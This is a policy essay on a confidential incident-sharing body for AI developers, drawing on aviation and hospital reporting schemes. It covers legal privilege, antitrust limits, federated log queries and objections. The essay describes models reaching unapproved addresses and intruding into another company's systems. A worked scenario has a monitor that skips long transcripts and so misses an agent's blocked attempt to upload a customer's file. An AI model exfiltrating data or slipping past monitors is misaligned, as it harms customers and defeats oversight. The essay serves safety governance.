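Developers would report to a body that neither regulates them nor competes with them. The best evidence comes from aviation, where pilots report to NASA rather than to their regulator. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe. A public research agency with no power to punish developers could receive the reports, as could a non-profit with public funding. Funding matters because, if six members paid equal shares, each would supply a sixth of the budget,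 and the body might hesitate to criticise a member it could not afford to lose.

The recipient should also take reports from contractors, employees and victims. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined reporting in nine US industries and found that different people often know about different incidents, or different parts of the same one. It cites a study of aircraft hitting wildlife in which air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Victims of AI incidents can also add information. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew whose models were responsible.

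Courts and regulators would still have access to logs, transcripts, settings, dates and the names of affected organisations. The privilege would cover the developer's analysis of causes, its interviews with staff and its correspondence with the organisation. Keeping the facts separate from the analysis is also the safest course for hospitals, and developers could do it with less effort because software writes their logs.

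A developer that failed to keep the original records would lose the privilege. Without this condition, the protected analysis could become the only account of what happened, as it nearly did in the case of the patient who fell in a Kentucky hospital. In its draft, SAFE already asks members to preserve prompts, records of what agents did, and the permissions and credentials the agents used.

The Forum's nine permitted uses are a good starting point for limiting how developers use shared information. The organisation could add a list of named readers who do not work on making models more capable, a record of who opened each report, and a penalty for misuse. Little public evidence shows that such limits work between AI developers, so they may withhold the findings their rivals would most like to have.

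To avoid antitrust problems, a reviewer at the organisation would remove release dates, prices and other competitively sensitive information before any member saw a report. The rules would also forbid members from promising each other delays. The Department of Justice accepted similar limits when energy companies asked in 2000 about sharing information about cyber threats. Felstead thinks direct relationships between labs allow a deeper exchange of expertise than an intermediary does, so engineers could still talk to each other with the reviewer on the call. The review of an urgent warning should take no more than a day. If it took longer, the organisation could send the technical check first and the explanation later.

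**Common definitions.** Incompatible forms and definitions have made it hard for hospitals to learn from each other nationally. Definitions based on observable facts should cause fewer disputes. SAFE's draft does this by making an event reportable regardless of what the model or its operator intended, even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Wei and Heim also distinguish hazards, which are faulty conditions, from the near misses and harm that can follow. For example, a test machine with an accidental internet connection is a hazard even before a model uses it. A report would be most useful at that stage.

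The Forum's published categories do not clearly cover a developer's own mistakes, so the organisation would need a category for faults in training, testing and monitoring. ARI sensibly advises that forms should allow as much information as possible but require very little. Hospitals' experience suggests that most of what can be learned from a report will be in the free text.

Membership would be reciprocal. To keep receiving analyses, a member would have to report certain kinds of near miss and answer questions the organisation sent to all members. A truthful answer of "none" would count as a contribution. PSOs have a weaker version of this rule, with no minimum number of reports.

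A public disclosure rule would require the developer to tell affected outsiders as soon as it identified them. If a model had got into someone else's system or harmed anyone, the developer would publish a short account within 30 days. For a near miss, the organisation would publish the lesson without naming the developer within 90 days, or sooner if every member had fixed the fault.

The 30-day limit comes from SAFE, whose members would also send a confidential report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90 days. OpenAI announced in September that it will publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases involving other companies will take longer. Its staff can appeal to senior leaders if a colleague decides against disclosure. Nobody has enough experience with these deadlines to know which is best.

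Accascina's principle for publication is "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow and temporary, and the company involved could object but not make the final decision. This is a good principle, partly because the best-documented case of one developer learning from another's failure began with a public post. A private channel that made such posts rarer could easily do more harm than good.

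### Asking every member the same question

Developers could also use the federated queries that HHS OIG suggested for hospitals. The organisation would write a question, such as how many test runs since January contacted an address outside the approved list. Each developer would search its own logs and return a count. The organisation would add up the counts, send developers the total, and help any developer that had found a problem.

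Anthropic's review in July was much like a federated query with only one respondent. Anthropic took the question from OpenAI's public post and found the answer in its own records, without showing a rival any transcripts. If the organisation had sent the same question to all six Forum members, it might also have found Meta's incident, perhaps before Meta announced it.

The incidents a company finds depend heavily on which records it searches. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the wider assessment covered about 481 million transcripts. Each member should therefore say how many records it searched and how many it could not search.

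Suppose five developers search a combined 500,000 test runs and find 12 cases. A sixth reports none in 100,000 runs, but its logs recorded outgoing connections for only 20,000 of them. At the others' rate, those 20,000 runs would contain about half a case on average, so finding none is hardly reassuring, and the right advice to that developer is to improve its logs.

The method suits developers better than hospitals in one respect, since software can already search most of developers' records. It also makes silence easier to notice, because others can see when a company refuses to answer a direct question but may never learn of an incident it didn't report. A false answer would be riskier for the company than silence, especially if an employee or outside evaluator could expose it.

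Federated queries find only problems that somebody has thought to ask about, so developers would need ordinary reports as well. Other members could infer a company's release plans from the number of tests it runs, which is a reason for the organisation not to pass on individual answers. Cryptographic methods can add up the answers without revealing any of them, even to the organisation, but then the organisation could not tell which member needed help or which always answered zero. With so few members, it would probably be better to trust the organisation with each answer and restrict who sees it.

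### One failure, from discovery to a rival's fix

Suppose a developer uses one AI model to read the transcripts of another and raise an alarm if it detects misbehaviour. The monitor skips any transcript that is too long for it to read, and the software wrongly records "no alarm". Over three months, 2,100 transcripts go unread. In one of them, an agent tried to upload a customer's file to a public website, but a firewall stopped it.

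| Day | What happens | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer finds the unread transcripts and the blocked upload | The engineer treats it as an ordinary bug, fixes it and tells nobody |
| 1 | The developer saves the logs and begins a protected analysis | Lawyers hold up the work while they decide whether a reporting law applies |
| 4 | The developer reports to the organisation | Managers expect rivals to guess the source and decide against it |
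| 5 | A reviewer removes the customer, the model's name and the size of the test programme | The reviewer is too slow, or removes so much that nobody can use the report |
| 6 | Members receive the lesson and a question: how many transcripts has your monitor skipped? | The message reaches a policy team instead of the engineers |
| 15 | Two rivals find the same fault and one cannot tell | The rival with poor logs answers "none" |
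| 30 | A rival changes its software so that an unread transcript raises an alarm | Reading long transcripts costs money, so the rival postpones the change |
| 90 | The organisation publishes the lesson without names | The developer argues that readers will still recognise it |

Reporting is most likely to fail at the first step, because staff may not recognise the problem, as happened at many hospitals and at OpenAI. Privilege does little to prevent this.

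Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of recognising a problem and then a 50% chance of reporting it, and a usable version of the report has a 90% chance of getting through review. A given rival with the same fault then has a 70% chance of checking for it and an 80% chance of fixing what it finds. The overall chance that the rival fixes the fault because of the report is about 13%. If privilege raises the chance of reporting from 50% to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 23%. If the company also recognises 80% of such problems instead of half, it rises to about 36%.

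Privilege nearly doubles the benefit in this example, but the rival still usually does not fix the fault in its own software. The organisation could improve the later stages by asking each member after 30 days whether it had fixed the fault and publishing how many had, but, like a PSO, it could not force members to act.

### Objections to the design

A reckless company could put its most damaging analysis into the protected system and then withhold it from the people the company harmed. Patient advocates suspect that some hospitals do this, and outsiders harmed by an AI test may know even less than patients do. The design addresses much of this objection by keeping the original records open, requiring the developer to tell victims, and removing the privilege if records are missing. Congress could also exclude deliberate violations from the privilege, as NASA's aviation scheme excludes them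 from its protection against penalties.

Victims who sue would still lose some useful evidence. If an engineer wrote in the analysis that managers had ignored three warnings, the victim could not obtain that sentence. The victim's lawyer could question the engineer under oath about warnings, but would have to think to ask. The argument for accepting this loss is that an engineer who expected a lawsuit might never have written the sentence, and then no other developer could have learned from it. That is plausible, but the hospital evidence does not show how often this happens.

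Free riding is harder to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI, now SpaceXAI, at 25% for its commitments to share information with other companies and governments, largely because its framework describes what the company "may" do. If membership were reciprocal, the organisation could withhold its analyses from such a developer. But withholding an urgent warning would also endanger the developer's users and anyone else its models could harm.

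The organisation would therefore have to send urgent warnings to every developer it could safely reach, and reserve its analyses, test sets and query results for contributors. A company that wanted only the warnings could still get them without contributing. Justin Philip Flores argued in a comment on Accascina's article that pilots report because it can spare them a penalty, and that lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies the same protection. Legal privilege and the results of federated queries would be a weaker incentive, though probably enough for a company that already takes safety seriously.

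The large developers could also use the organisation against smaller ones. They would see each other's analyses first and have the most say over what counts as an incident. Hanley and Rao distrust the big companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Accascina also worries about founders' influence, and compares SAFE with the private body that manages internet names, which took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy. He wants public institutions such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to help write the definitions from the beginning.

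Fees based on revenue, published entry rules and board seats for outsiders would help keep membership open. Publishing the lessons would let a start-up benefit without joining. Members handling working jailbreaks need good security, but a rule strict enough to prevent leaks could shut out a company with ten employees. That company could join at a lower level and receive a description of each weakness and a test for it, but not the full collection of attacks. Chinese developers would remain a problem because rivals would object to sharing with them, even though users of Chinese models face many of the same dangers.

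Companies might also use voluntary sharing as an argument against regulation, pointing to the organisation as proof that they were dealing with the problem. The Competitive Enterprise Institute has made a similar argument, that a safe harbour would reduce the need for heavy rules. By contrast, Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its own disclosures would inform shared standards and regulation.

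Wei and Heim found that systems designed for learning and systems designed to hold companies responsible usually need opposite rules, so few succeed at both. This is a good reason to have one of each. People report more to a body that cannot fine them, but another body must be able to fine companies that break the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes incident reporting as a way to narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know. A purely private exchange would not narrow that gap.

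The law creating the privilege should therefore state that a report to the organisation does not count as a report to the government or justify delaying one. It could also require the organisation to publish combined figures that would help officials write better rules, such as how many developers had the same fault and how long they took to fix it.

None of this would stop a company from lobbying against regulation. Congress could limit the damage by making the privilege expire after five years unless those totals showed that members were acting on what they learned. Reports filed before then would stay protected, which would avoid some of the confusion that followed the lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity law.
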